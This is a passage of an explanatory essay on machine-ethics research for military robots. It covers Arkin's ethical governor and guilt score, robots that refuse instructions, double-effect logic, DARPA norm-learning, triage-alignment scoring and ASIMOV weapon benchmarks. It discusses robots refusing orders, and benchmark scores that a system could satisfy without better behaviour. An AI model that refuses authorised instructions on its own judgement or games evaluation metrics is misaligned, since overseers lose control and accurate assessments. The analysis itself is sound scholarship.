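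The logic works, but the hard part is establishing who the people are and where they are standing, and the simulator supplied that information to the software. The rule also protects mourners only while they are near the cemetery, and someone with a conscience would be unlikely to decide whether to spare a funeral on that basis. If the same men carried the coffin down the road and out of range of the landmark, the prohibition would no longer apply, and the drone could attack them if an obligation applied and the expected damage was low enough.

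A commander can also overrule the governor, even when the order is unlawful. According to Communications of the ACM, a component called the responsibility advisor explains why the robot is refusing, and two people must then sign off before it fires. The system sends a message to military lawyers for later review, which Arkin hopes would discourage illegal attacks. The operator can also press a button to stop the robot from shooting.

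### A number called guilt

The governor works before the robot fires, and a program called the ethical adaptor works afterward. The adaptor keeps a running score that Arkin's team named guilt, though the team stressed that the robot feels nothing. After each attack, the robot compares the damage it can observe with the damage it forecast. Unexpected harm raises the score, and criticism from operators can too. The score cannot fall during a mission unless an operator overrides it.

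The team adapted its formula from a psychological model of human guilt:

Guilt = a × (β − θ)

β is the weight of what happened, θ is a threshold set for each robot before the mission, and a is a discount for the mission's importance. It is 1 for missions of low importance, 0.75 for medium and 0.5 for high. To get β, the software counts four kinds of harm, multiplies each by a weight and adds any contribution from operators. The weights in the demonstration were as follows.

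| Harm | Weight |
| --- | --- |
| Friendly casualties | Infinite |
| Noncombatant casualties | 1 |
| Noncombatant casualties beyond what the target's importance allowed | 50 |
| Damage to civilian buildings beyond what the target's importance allowed | 25 |

Arkin and colleagues work through a mission of medium importance. A robot helicopter drops a guided bomb after forecasting no harm to civilians. Ground troops then report two dead noncombatants, and the robot sees a badly damaged building nearby. The software treats both errors as one step of underestimation, so the sum is 0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25), or 57.75. (The threshold and the operators' contribution drop out of this example.)

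Each class of weapon has its own guilt limit, and the most destructive weapons have the lowest. A score of 57.75 switches off the guided bombs, so the helicopter attacks its next target with missiles. More noncombatants die, the score reaches its maximum of 100, and every weapon is disabled. The helicopter can still do reconnaissance, but it cannot fire again until somebody reviews the mission or an operator overrides the block.

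The team calls all these numbers arbitrary placeholders, so it would be unfair to treat them as policy, but they show how much moral judgement a designer can put into a few weights. A single friendly casualty disarms the robot completely. A civilian death within the permitted number adds only 0.75 on this mission, so the robot could cause 133 such deaths before that term alone exceeded 100, although it would lose its larger weapons earlier. Military importance counts twice, because it raises the amount of harm the software excuses and then reduces the guilt for the rest.

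Other weights would give other results. The adaptor's main merit is that it mostly errs on the side of safety, since a rising score can only take weapons away. Its main drawback is that it responds to a bad forecast only after people have died as a result. The design also included a review after each mission that could add new prohibitions, but the team had not built that part.

### The human soldier as the standard

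Arkin argues in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* that a robot at war needs to behave better than human soldiers in comparable circumstances, not perfectly, and that soldiers often behave badly. His main evidence is an Army mental health team's survey of American troops in Iraq. The team questioned 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines in August and September 2006, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Report highlights effects of repeat deployments on US soldiers*. The table shows some of the answers Arkin used, with exact figures on torture from the Associated Press (2007).

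| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade who injured or killed an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Torture should be allowed to gather important information | 36% | 39% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

About 10% of the troops said they had mistreated noncombatants, and those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have done so. The survey counted hitting or kicking someone and needlessly damaging property as mistreatment, so the figure is not a rate of killing. Some troops may also not have reported worse acts. The other answers are mostly about attitudes, which poorly predict what soldiers do under fire.

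Arkin gives six reasons why a robot might do better than a human soldier. It has no need to protect itself, so it can wait when it is unsure. It may eventually have better sensors than a person, and it can combine information from more sources. It feels no fear or anger. It need not fall into "scenario fulfilment", the habit of fitting new facts to an expected story, which he thinks contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A robot serving alongside soldiers could also report their crimes, and its presence might discourage them from committing any.

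These are good reasons to think such a machine is possible, but the survey covered only soldiers, and nobody had built a robot whose conduct could be compared with theirs. Arkin also says little about how human weakness protects people. He cites interviews with 400 men from the Second World War, of whom only 15% had fired at enemy positions although 80% had the chance. Historians have disputed that research, but if it is even roughly right, many soldiers are reluctant to kill, and a robot would lack that reluctance unless somebody designed a substitute.

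### What the machine must already know

Every safeguard in the governor depends on D, the machine's identification of its target. The roboticist Noel Sharkey has long objected that machines cannot reliably tell civilians from fighters, and that the law offers no definition of a civilian that a programmer could simply encode. Arkin and colleagues concede much of this. They assume accurate identification, which they say was beyond the state of the art in most situations when they wrote. Machine vision has improved greatly since then, but better images don't settle whom the machine may attack. A man with a rifle may be an insurgent, a guard or a farmer, and an insurgent who is surrendering is no longer a lawful target.

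High accuracy can also be misleading. Suppose a village has 980 civilians and 20 fighters, and a machine classifies 95% of each group correctly. It will flag 19 fighters and 49 civilians, so about 72% of the people it flags will be civilians. A governor could guard against this by requiring a much higher probability that a person is a fighter, but only if the machine's estimate of that probability accounts for how rare fighters are.

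People supply some of the governor's facts, and people make mistakes. *Compliance Trap* (Holder, 2022) examines a 2010 air strike in Uruzgan, Afghanistan, that killed as many as 23 civilians. The Americans believed that three vehicles were carrying Taliban fighters towards a special forces team. A governor relying on this identification would have had little basis for stopping the strike. Arkin could answer that a machine free of scenario fulfilment might have interpreted the evidence differently. That is possible, but the improvement would have to come from the machine's perception, not from the governor.

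The law is also harder to turn into rules for a machine than the cemetery case suggests. Schieman, in the journal *Existenz*, points out that the laws of war vary in how abstract they are, stand in a hierarchy and use words whose meanings shift. A ban on attacks near a hospital can be coded as a distance on a map, but a duty to take all feasible precautions can't be reduced to a measurement like that. The American research organisation CNA (2018) calls compliance with humanitarian law necessary for an autonomous weapon but not sufficient to prevent inadvertent casualties. It draws a comparison with self-driving cars that followed the rules of the road but still crashed because they failed to anticipate bad human drivers.

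The philosopher Andreas Matthias questioned the whole idea in *Is the Concept of an Ethical Governor Philosophically Sound?* (2011), objecting that a filter that blocks certain outputs does not exercise moral judgement. The governor cannot assess whether a rule is just or detect a wrong that no rule covers. It also takes some of its rules from the army it is supposed to restrain.

Arkin has answered several of these points. He argues that a robot unsure about a target could move closer to check, taking a risk that no commander would ask a soldier to take. He and his colleagues contend that the law of war already includes compassion for civilians, the wounded and others, so a robot that strictly follows the law will behave compassionately. He has also supported a moratorium on such weapons until they can meet his standard.

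The reply about compassion works reasonably well against Matthias. A civilian whom the governor spares has little reason to care whether it exercised judgement, and Schieman likewise accepts that machines that merely complied with the law might leave everyone better off. But the reply doesn't answer Sharkey's objection, because even a robot with perfect rules will misapply them if it mistakes a civilian for a fighter.

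### The Navy pays for moral competence

In May 2014 the Office of Naval Research announced a much larger project. Smithsonian Magazine reported a grant of $7.5 million over five years to Tufts, Brown, Yale and Georgetown universities and Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute. That is 25 times Arkin's grant, but it averages $300,000 a year for each university.

Tufts University's *Moral Competence in Computational Architectures for Robots* describes the project's aims as finding what human moral competence consists of, modelling it, and showing how robots could reason and act ethically. Matthias Scheutz of Tufts, who led the project, defined moral competence in Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute's *Teaching robots right from wrong* as roughly the ability to learn, reason with, act upon and talk about the laws and conventions that people tend to agree on. This is a more demanding goal than the governor's,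 since a robot would have to explain and discuss its choices. In Brown University's *Can a machine have morals?* (2014), the psychologist Bertram Malle said that "keeping robots amoral would simply be unethical". His group at Brown studied how machines might learn human norms.

The Navy's reason was more practical. Naval Technology quoted Paul Bello, who managed the grant, as saying that unmanned systems were still "dumb" compared with a human, but that automation was arriving at a faster pace.

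### When a robot may reject an order

Arkin's Army project included an online survey in which 59% of participants thought an autonomous robot should have the right to refuse an order it found unethical. The typical respondent was a man in his twenties or thirties who liked robots, so the result is weak evidence of what the general public thinks. The Navy project examined how a robot could decide whether to refuse an order.

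Gordon Briggs knew the earlier work, having presented Arkin's architecture to a Tufts computing course in his slides on *Governing Lethal Behavior* (2010). In *"Sorry, I Can't Do That"* (2015), Briggs and Scheutz set out five conditions that a robot should check before it accepts an instruction:

1. Knowledge: does the robot know how to do it?
2. Capacity: is it physically able to do it?
3. Priority and timing: can it do it now, given its other goals?
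4. Social role: does this person's relation to the robot oblige it to obey?
5. Permissibility: would doing it break a norm?

The robot checks the conditions and, if one fails, rejects the instruction and gives the reason. Briggs and Scheutz demonstrated this with a small humanoid robot on a table. When a person told it to walk forward at the table's edge, it declined because there was no support ahead. The person promised to catch it, and the robot then walked. In another exchange, the robot refused to turn off its obstacle detection because the speaker lacked the authority to order that.

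When a robot explains a refusal, the person giving the order can correct a misunderstanding, but a dishonest person can also lie to overcome the objection. The robot at the table's edge took the promise on trust. An officer could likewise tell an armed robot that a building was empty, and the robot would drop its objection unless it had some way to check.

Only the fifth condition concerns wrongdoing. The first three cover what the robot cannot do, or cannot do yet. The fourth can just as well strengthen obedience, by helping the robot ignore strangers and enemies and listen to its own commanders. The danger was also to the robot itself when it stood at the table's edge. Briggs and Scheutz made refusal part of the robot's reasoning, but the norms that would make it refuse to hurt someone still had to come from elsewhere.

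### Turning double effect into a proof

Naveen Govindarajulu and Selmer Bringsjord worked on such a norm at Rensselaer, the doctrine of double effect. This principle from medieval philosophy concerns acts that do both good and harm. Under it, a pilot may be justified in bombing an arms factory while foreseeing that some people living nearby will die, but not in bombing those people to terrify the factory's workers, even if the same number die.

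Arkin's governor draws on a related principle from the philosopher Michael Walzer, which requires an attacker to try to reduce civilian deaths, not merely accept them. The governor applies this principle by counting expected damage and does not represent anyone's intentions. In an interview with Robohub, Arkin credited Bringsjord with earlier work applying deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, to machine morality. Arkin mostly used a simpler logic because he thought the military rules were explicit enough.

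In *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017), Govindarajulu and Bringsjord used a logic that can express what an agent believes, intends and ought to do, and how events change the world over time. Their program permits an act if it can establish four things:

- Nothing forbids the act in itself.
- The good outweighs the harm by more than a chosen margin.
- The agent intends some of the good effects and none of the bad ones.
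- The bad effects are not the means of producing the good ones.

To check the second condition, the program assigns a value at each moment to every relevant fact, such as the fact that a certain person is alive. It adds the values of the facts the act brings about, subtracts the values of the facts the act ends, and sums the result over a fixed period. The total must be greater than the margin, γ.

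They tried the program on versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill several people. Diverting it onto a side track, where it will kill one person, meets the conditions because that death does nothing to save the others. Pushing somebody in front of the trolley fails because the person's body is what stops it. A program that only counted deaths would treat the two acts alike, since each kills one person and saves the rest.

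The ban on using harm as a means adds to Arkin's rule. It would rule out terror bombing even where the expected benefits outweighed the harms, though humanitarian law already forbids that. It would not necessarily protect the people in Arkin's taxi, because their deaths would be a side effect. Somebody must also choose the value of each life and the margin γ, and these numbers are arbitrary, like those in the guilt score.

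Govindarajulu and Bringsjord proposed that engineers could either build a machine around the doctrine or add a layer that checks the decisions of an existing machine of any design. The layer needs the machine's goals and predicted effects as input. A conventional planning program can supply these, but a large neural network may have no readable list of goals. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord offered only preliminary sketches of the added layer.

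### What became of the work

All of these demonstrations were small. Arkin's team tested the governor and the adaptor in MissionLab, a simulator, with invented weapon statistics. Briggs and Scheutz used a tabletop robot, and Govindarajulu and Bringsjord used short stories written in formal logic. None of the three groups tested restraint on an armed vehicle with real sensors, among real people.

As far as is publicly known, the US military had not fielded any of this software by 2026. Arkin said that researchers on such projects "get little or no feedback", and that he didn't know whether the Pentagon meant to use his design, although officials kept talking to him. This fits the Government Accountability Office's finding that research needs a customer, since nobody had publicly named a weapon that would use a governor.

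The ideas lasted longer as scholarship. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord later formalised self-sacrifice, and Briggs, Scheutz and others returned to their subject in 2022 with *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'*. Lawyers also took up the subject. *Should Robots Refuse?* (2021) discusses the duty to disobey orders and extends the question to nuclear launch.

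## Machines that learn human norms and copy human judgement

The ethical governor and the program for double effect both apply written rules. Many of the norms people follow are unwritten, and DARPA has funded two attempts to learn these from people. A project at Brown University taught software what people think is allowed in a particular place. A later programme, In the Moment, tries to copy the judgement of people whom the military already trusts.

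### What people may do in a library

Bertram Malle, the Brown psychologist who also worked on the Navy's moral competence project, led the earlier effort with colleagues at Tufts. In *Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents* (2015), Malle, Scheutz and Austerweil had argued that people learn norms flexibly, store them in a structured form, activate them according to context and keep updating them. DARPA and the Office of Naval Research both funded experiments on these ideas.

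DARPA's *Teaching Robots "Manners"* (2017) announced the results of the agency's project when it ended, using the example of a phone that rings in a library. Its owner silences it, whispers an answer and goes outside to talk, which an automatic phone-answering system would not do. Brown's computer science department preferred the phrase "moral norms", which Polhemus (2017) put in the headline of *DARPA Looks At New Work From HCRI And Bertram Malle*. "Manners" was more accurate, because the published tests dealt with actions such as reading, talking and walking.

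*Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems* (Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues, 2017) describes how the researchers collected the norms by showing 100 online workers photographs of everyday scenes, such as a library or a jogging path. Workers had 60 seconds per picture to type in actions. Some listed actions that are allowed there, some listed actions that are not allowed, and others listed actions that one is supposed to do. Among those listing permitted actions for the library, 84% mentioned reading and 68% studying. The lists were very specific to each scene, and of the 56 actions that people most often listed as permitted across eight scenes, only five appeared for more than one scene.

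Another 360 workers then judged 14 actions for each picture, half from that scene's own list and half from the lists for other scenes. On average, they accepted 97.2% of the permissions that belonged to the scene and 66.1% of those from other scenes. For the library, they accepted only 43% of the permissions from other scenes. A robot therefore has to learn which actions are acceptable in each setting, such as running on a jogging path.

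### Learning from people who disagree

The team recorded each norm as a context, an action, a verdict (obligatory, forbidden or permitted) and a range from α to β. α is the weight of evidence for the norm, and β is 1 minus the weight of evidence against it. The gap between them represents uncertainty from a lack of evidence. If people split evenly on whether one may talk, a machine with plenty of evidence has a narrow range around 0.5, while a machine with no evidence has a range from 0 to 1. An ordinary probability of 0.5 would not distinguish these cases.

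The software updates both ends of the range after each piece of evidence:

New value = p₁ × old value + p₂ × value suggested by the new evidence

The weights p₁ and p₂ add up to 1. Suppose p₂ is 0.1 and the machine starts at [0, 1]. If one person tells it that talking is allowed, the range becomes [0.1, 1]. If a second person disagrees, the range becomes [0.09, 0.9]. The range gets narrower even when people contradict each other, so a narrow range means only that the machine has a lot of evidence.

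In *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle tested the method on two simulated agents that moved from a library into a boardroom. The agents learned from the workers' survey answers, which stood in for behaviour the agents might observe. One agent always knew which room it was in, while the other was unsure near the door. The table shows what each agent learned about talking and walking.

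| Action | People who said it was allowed | Agent sure of its location | Agent unsure near the door |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Talking in the library | 42% | 0.27 to 0.64 | 0.57 to 0.78 |
| Walking in the library | 91% | 0.57 to 0.94 | 0.45 to 0.67 |
| Talking in the boardroom | 100% | 0.62 to 1.0 | 0.69 to 0.91 |
| Walking in the boardroom | 32% | 0.21 to 0.57 | 0.33 to 0.55 |

The survey covered ten combinations of room and action. The first agent's range contained the survey figure in all ten, and the second agent's in only four. The second agent's range was also narrower in every row of the table, because it counted what it saw near the door as evidence about both rooms. Its ranges therefore indicated less uncertainty, even though it was wrong more often. For a military robot, the equivalent of the doorway might be the moment when a firefight ends and the people in front of the robot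 become prisoners.

A more basic problem with learning by observation is that it treats what people do as evidence of what they approve of. Malle said in C4ISRNET's *Research looks to make machines a little more human* (2017) that a robot on a mission would need to know the laws of war, the rules of engagement and the unspoken norms of an Army platoon or a Navy SEAL team. These can conflict. If a platoon routinely beats prisoners, a robot that learns by watching it will classify beatings as permitted. Designers can give some sources more weight than others, so that a legal manual counts for more than the platoon's behaviour, but somebody then has to decide that the law comes first, as Arkin did when he wrote his constraints.

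### How far the norm work got

DARPA announced in 2017 that the team had created a model of human norms that programmers could code into machines. In the same announcement, Reza Ghanadan, the programme manager, said nobody yet knew how to build meaningful norm processing into working systems. He told C4ISRNET that the research was at level 1 of technical maturity and would need to reach level 3 or 4 before anyone deployed it. Malle said nobody was using the model.

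The researchers later became more cautious. Malle, Bello and Scheutz wrote in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (2019) that there was still no solid model of how people represent, activate and learn norms. Malle, Rosen and colleagues repeated the point in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots* and offered "first steps" towards such a model. The DARPA project had produced a way to write norms down and a learning rule that worked on survey data, which is less than the announcement suggested.

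*What am I allowed to do here?* (2020) applied the same kind of norm to a physical robot called Pepper. When Pepper enters a new place, such as a bathroom, it asks a human partner which of its actions are obligatory or forbidden there. Asking is safer than watching, since people often do things they know they shouldn't. But the robot can't tell whether its partner's answers are right.

### Decisions with no agreed answer

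DARPA designed its In the Moment programme for decisions where experts disagree, unlike everyday norms such as how to behave in a library, on which people largely agree. *In the Moment (ITM)* (2022), the programme's solicitation, defines a difficult decision as one where trusted people often disagree and no right answer exists. The people deciding also have too little time, information or equipment, and their values conflict. The main example is triage, or deciding which casualties to treat first. The programme would begin with small units in remote places and move on to disasters that overwhelm a hospital.

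DARPA wanted algorithms that make such decisions with the "human off the loop", meaning no person approves each choice. It excluded approaches that needed a person's help with the difficult decisions. By contrast, the earlier urban drone programme, URSA, had machines check with an operator when uncertain.

The agency also wanted values that users could change. It argued that designers of self-driving cars can set a car's risk tolerance once, during training, because the rules of the road rarely change. Rules of engagement and commander's intent vary with the situation, so a military algorithm would have to adapt to them.

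Engineers normally test an algorithm against known answers, but here there are none. When DARPA (2022) announced the programme, its first manager, Matt Turek, explained a solution he had taken from medical imaging. Where nobody knows the true boundary of something in a scan, researchers compare the algorithm's outline with outlines drawn by several experts, and consider it comparable to a human's if it falls within the experts' spread. But those experts are all trying to find the same physical edge, whereas medics who disagree about triage may know the same facts and value different things.

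### From a medic's choices to a score

DARPA's method starts with a group of trusted medics, perhaps only three to five. Each answers questions about imaginary emergencies, mostly by choosing from a short list of options. Researchers use the answers to estimate each medic's attributes, such as willingness to take risks. An algorithm then answers the same questions, and the researchers compare its attributes with those of the medics. The result is an alignment score, usually from 0 (no match) to 1 (full match). DARPA left the exact formula to the research teams.

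Suppose a surgeon's answers give her 0.8 for risk aversion and 0.1 for moral desert, the tendency to favour patients who seem to deserve help more. An algorithm at 0.7 and 0.2 would get a high alignment score with her, and one at 0.3 and 0.9 would get a low score. Neither alignment score would reflect medical skill, because DARPA's *Predictive Architectures for Decision-Making (PPADM) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) defines these attributes as things that shape an expert's decisions apart from competence and expertise.

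In the first phase, the teams' algorithms had to match the largest cluster of medics in the group, which could be three people out of five, or even two. If only the medics outside that cluster treated civilians and soldiers equally, the algorithm would not learn to do so. In the second phase, the target was a single person, such as the surgeon in charge of a combat hospital.

DARPA (2023) named Kitware and Parallax Advanced Research to build the algorithms and CACI International to carry out the evaluation. A University of Maryland laboratory and the Institute for Defense Analyses, which had also worked on URSA, would handle policy and bring in advisers on ethics and law.

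### A thief and the person who tried to stop him

Language models became one of the programme's main tools. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024), by Hu and colleagues, introduced a set of triage scenarios for testing them. Each scenario has some background, a question and several possible decisions, which the researchers labelled as high or low on an attribute. The six attributes, chosen from earlier research and interviews with triage experts, are protocol focus, fairness, risk aversion, continuing care (staying with current patients), moral desert and utilitarianism.

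In this test, a model's answer counts as "correct" if it matches the attribute level the researchers set, so a model set to low fairness is correct when it picks the less fair option. *DecisionFlow* (2025), which used the same attributes, includes a low-fairness instruction that refers to priorities reflecting the "unique demands" of a military setting. Researchers need both ends of the scale to check that they can control a model, so the instruction isn't evidence that anyone wants unfair triage. However, the same method can make a machine less fair as easily as more fair.

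*ALIGN* (2025), which describes software for comparing models with different settings, works through a scenario with two injured people, a thief and someone who tried to stop him. The thief is more seriously injured. With no target attribute, the model treats the thief first and cites his injuries. When the researchers set the target to high moral desert, the model treats the other person first because that person has more "moral merit".

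Two surgeons could disagree about who should be treated first. Surgeon A has a low score for moral desert and ranks patients by their injuries, while Surgeon B has a high score and thinks the thief should wait. An algorithm that treats the thief first is well aligned with A and badly aligned with B. If the hospital put B in charge, engineers following DARPA's plan would adjust the algorithm until it made the thief wait, which would raise its alignment score even though nothing about either patient had changed.

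If both patients were wounded soldiers, the First Geneva Convention would allow only urgent medical reasons to determine who is treated first. Acting on Surgeon B's preference would then be unlawful, and the case would have a right answer even if some experts disagreed with it.

Later software made this kind of adjustment more precise. Kitware (2025) acknowledged on a research poster that earlier methods using language models offered only coarse control and were affected by the models' own biases. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* describes a newer method in which a language model scores each option on each attribute and a separate statistical step makes the recommendation. A reviewer can then see which scores led to the choice. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) extended the approach beyond triage by adapting a collection of dialogues labelled with moral rules of thumb. It calls a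 test "steerable" if it measures whether a model can be moved across a range of values, including trade-offs between them.

### Do people delegate to the closer match?

DARPA defined trust as a person's willingness to hand a difficult decision to an algorithm. In its proposed experiment, triage professionals would compare the answers of an aligned algorithm, a baseline algorithm and an experienced human without knowing which was which. The baseline could be the same software with the attributes switched off. DARPA set three preliminary targets.

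| Measure | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How often professionals prefer the aligned algorithm to the baseline | 60% | 85% (80% elsewhere in the solicitation) |
| Correlation between alignment score and people's own ratings of trust | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| How closely the algorithm matches its human target | Within the largest cluster | Within one person's attributes |

If alignment made no difference, professionals would choose the aligned algorithm about half the time. The first-phase target was only ten percentage points higher, so a team could meet it even if professionals preferred the baseline in 40% of comparisons. With a correlation of 0.3, many people could also distrust an algorithm that matches them well.

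The reported results favour DARPA's hypothesis. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* claims that its first-phase algorithms matched human decision-makers better than the baselines did and earned higher trust ratings. *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems* (2025) gives its main finding in its title. Jennifer McVay of CACI, the programme's evaluator, presented the same conclusion in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, along with a check in virtual reality. CACI's evidence is stronger than Kitware's because CACI did not build the algorithms, but both companies worked for DARPA. Even a small effect can "predict" delegation, so the finding does not establish that people would delegate decisions about real patients to AI.

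British defence researchers have also tested whether aligned triage software makes people more willing to delegate. According to UK Defence Journal's *AI tested to support battlefield medical decisions*, participants learned only afterwards that they had been dealing with AI, and the researchers were still analysing the results when the article appeared. Hiding the AI prevents prejudice for or against machines from affecting the results. But medics in a real war would presumably know they were using AI, and that prejudice would affect whether they used it.

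DARPA still treats parts of the theory as unproven. In August 2025 it published a call under the federal Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) scheme for research on the attributes behind difficult decisions. One aim was to validate the hypothesis that such attributes can be identified, measured and linked to what people decide. The agency told bidders that there was no standard list of attributes and that "we need to understand what to align to". It had also just added cyber defence to the programme. Attributes used in triage, such as moral desert, may not carry over, since it is hard to see what moral desert would mean for a computer network.

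### When the trusted person is wrong

Turek (2024), in *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*, describes the alignment score as a way to establish "appropriate trust". On its podcast page *When should machines decide*, DARPA similarly hopes for AI that people are willing to trust and would "not be foolish" to trust. The delegation experiment tests only whether people are willing to trust the AI, not whether trusting it would be foolish.

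A group of respected medics might all tend to treat their own side's wounded before enemy prisoners with worse injuries. If an algorithm copied them almost perfectly, other medics with the same bias might find its answers sensible and prefer it to a baseline that ranks everyone by severity of injury. The algorithm could then meet all three of DARPA's targets while breaking the law on the treatment of the wounded. Its bias would even help it meet the targets, because the baseline would look wrong to the medics comparing the two.

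Copying human judgement also spreads its errors. One of DARPA's examples is a machine that gives soldiers with little medical training the judgement of a few carefully chosen experts, who would become the standard for the entire force. An algorithm that copied a surgeon's bad habit could harm patients wherever the military used it, not just in one hospital.

Defenders of In the Moment can reply that the programme deals only with decisions that have no right answer, so the trusted person cannot be wrong in the way the objection assumes. Every algorithm must also have priorities. If nobody chooses them, they come from the text the language model learned from. A hospital commander who must answer for the machine's decisions has a fair claim to choose them instead. This is a good argument for matching the commander's priorities when deciding, for example, whether to give the last unit of blood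 to a patient with a poor chance of survival or keep it for someone who may arrive later.

But some answers can be wrong even when no single answer is right. Reasonable medics may disagree about who should get the last unit of blood, but none of them should sell it. A safer design would first reject options that the law forbids, as Arkin's governor does, and then use the medic's attributes to choose among the rest. DARPA's plan allows this, since it lets algorithms draw on documents such as Pentagon policy and rules of engagement and provides for legal and ethical advisers. However, none of the plan's three numerical targets would penalise an algorithm that faithfully copied an unlawful preference.

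An AI may also match a person's decisions without sharing their reasons. Two medics might both give priority to the person who stopped the thief, one because he deserves it and the other because he can return to duty sooner. They would choose differently if he were too badly hurt to fight again. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study from outside the programme, tests the two kinds of match separately. It gives each participant three AI advisers across eight everyday dilemmas. One matches the participant's values in both decision and reasons, one only in the decision and one only in the reasons. Participants then choose whether to consult each adviser on new tasks, let it draft a message or let it act for them. In the Moment infers people's reasons from their answers to multiple-choice questions, so it needs enough varied cases to tell such medics apart.

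In principle, copying a person's judgement could produce a machine that refuses unlawful orders. An algorithm closely matched to an officer who would never shoot prisoners might also refuse to shoot them. But researchers would have to include unlawful orders in the test questions, and none of the six triage attributes measures willingness to disobey. The military would also choose whom to copy, and a commander who disliked refusals could choose an officer who always obeyed.

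## ASIMOV: DARPA's attempt to measure the ethics of autonomous weapons

In the Moment tries to put human priorities into software. ASIMOV, which DARPA started two years later, funds tests that would score how ethically a weapon behaves, regardless of who built it. DARPA's January 2024 solicitation, *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program*, asked for benchmarks that measure the ethical difficulty of a military situation and the readiness of an autonomous system to act in it.

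The programme covers autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. DARPA reasoned that lethal weapons are the hardest case because they operate with little information among enemies who try to deceive them. A benchmark good enough for weapons would therefore set a high standard for everything else.

When DARPA (2024) announced the contracts that December, it listed what ASIMOV is not doing, including building weapons, developing autonomous systems and designing algorithms for them. ASIMOV is therefore research on machine ethics but not quite conscience research. A benchmark might show that a drone fires on ambulances, but it wouldn't make the drone stop. It could have that effect indirectly, if engineers start working towards a score that buyers care about. (A set of robot safety tests by Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025),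 in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, also goes by the name ASIMOV but has nothing to do with DARPA's programme.)

### From five principles to things a computer can count

Under the Pentagon's five ethical principles for AI, systems should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. ASIMOV's teams have to break each principle into key attributes, break those into "values, actions and behaviours", and tie these to observables, which are data that test software can record. In one chain built from DARPA's examples, a governable system fulfils its intended function, which means it detects and avoids unintended consequences, and the test software records whether the system could predict those consequences.

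DARPA's sample observables fall into three groups. Some concern sensing, such as whether the machine found and classified the target. Others concern the surroundings, such as the weather, nearby people and property, and places on the no-strike list. The rest concern the decision to attack, including the rules of engagement, the commander's intent, the estimate of collateral damage, the amount of force and whether the machine had another choice.

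Two of the five principles fit this scheme badly. DARPA's example for "equitable" is that developers took deliberate steps to minimise bias, and its example for "traceable" is that they used transparent and auditable methods. Both describe the conduct of the weapon's makers, so nobody can observe them by watching a drone fly through a simulated town, and a weapon's scores on them could rise without its behaviour improving.

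### How a test works

DARPA uses three terms for the parts of a test. The Reference is the benchmark for a class of systems, here autonomous weapons. An Instance is one scenario, such as a drone looking for a radar truck in a town. An Approach is the software under test. The team runs the Approach through the Instance and scores it with the Reference. DARPA compares this to how a builder uses the American electrical code, taking the sections that apply to a house or a factory and checking a particular job against them.

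The scores are autonomy readiness levels. DARPA modelled them on technology readiness levels, a scale from the 1970s that rates how mature an invention is. A weapon gets a separate level for each principle, so it might reach level 5 for "responsible" and level 8 for "equitable". The teams decide how many levels there are and what each requires.

To get enough data, each team builds software that generates scenes as a camera, an infrared sensor, a laser scanner or a radar would record them. The first scenes involve simple tasks, such as recognising particular fighters. Later ones add more targets, worse communications, changed rules of engagement or enemy deception. For the second phase, DARPA suggested scenes with commands that raise dilemmas under humanitarian law, and scenes with perfidy, such as pretending to surrender in order to attack.

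A score based only on what the machine does could be misleading. If a drone does not fire at a truck, it may have detected children nearby, or it may have failed to detect the truck. DARPA therefore wants "test ports", points at which the test software can read intermediate results, such as how the drone classified the object, how much collateral damage it estimated and which rule it applied. These would let testers judge the drone's ethics separately from its ability to recognize objects.

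Test ports need software that outsiders can inspect. DARPA required the teams to test open-source or otherwise "white box" programs, and warned that future weapons might have to be at least partly open. A large neural network may contain no number that corresponds to expected collateral damage, so designers might have to add one for a test port to read. Contractors are unlikely to publish the software in their real weapons, so the first tests have to use stand-ins.

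### Coverage, Repeatability and Compactness

DARPA judges the benchmarks themselves by three metrics, which help it decide whether a team keeps its funding.

| Metric | What it measures | DARPA's example | Phase I target | Phase II target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coverage | Share of cases that the benchmark can measure | 800 of 1,000 cases, or 80% | 80% | 95% |
| Repeatability | Share of similar cases that get the right level | 30 of 50 cases, or 60% | 68% | 95% |
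| Compactness | How far a team can cut the inputs while keeping most of the Coverage | 100 inputs cut to 40, or 2.5 | None | Not yet set |

(The Repeatability targets match the shares of a normal distribution that lie within one and two standard deviations of the mean, which may be where DARPA got them.)

DARPA defines Coverage loosely, counting a case if the benchmark measures it "correctly, or without outputting an error". The second standard is much weaker than the first. A program that gave every drone full marks would never output an error, so on that reading its Coverage would be 100%.

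Repeatability is similarly ambiguous. DARPA counts 30 cases in the worked example because they return the same scores, but in its table of targets it counts the times the benchmark returns "the correct level". A scorer that put every weapon at level 5 in every scene would have perfect Repeatability in the first sense but would be worthless. The second sense rules out such a scorer, but only if someone has already decided the correct level for each case.

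The benchmark's validity therefore depends on who supplies the right answers. The teams define the levels and the scoring, a government team checks them, and an advisory group comments. The "user community" decides which conditions the benchmark must cover, and DARPA expected more than 100. Some answers are easy, such as a low score for a drone that bombs a marked hospital with no fighters in it. Others depend on whether expected deaths are excessive, which even lawyers may dispute. DARPA's In the Moment program dealt with such disagreement by measuring how closely a machine matched a chosen person. ASIMOV needs either an agreed answer or someone with the authority to set one.

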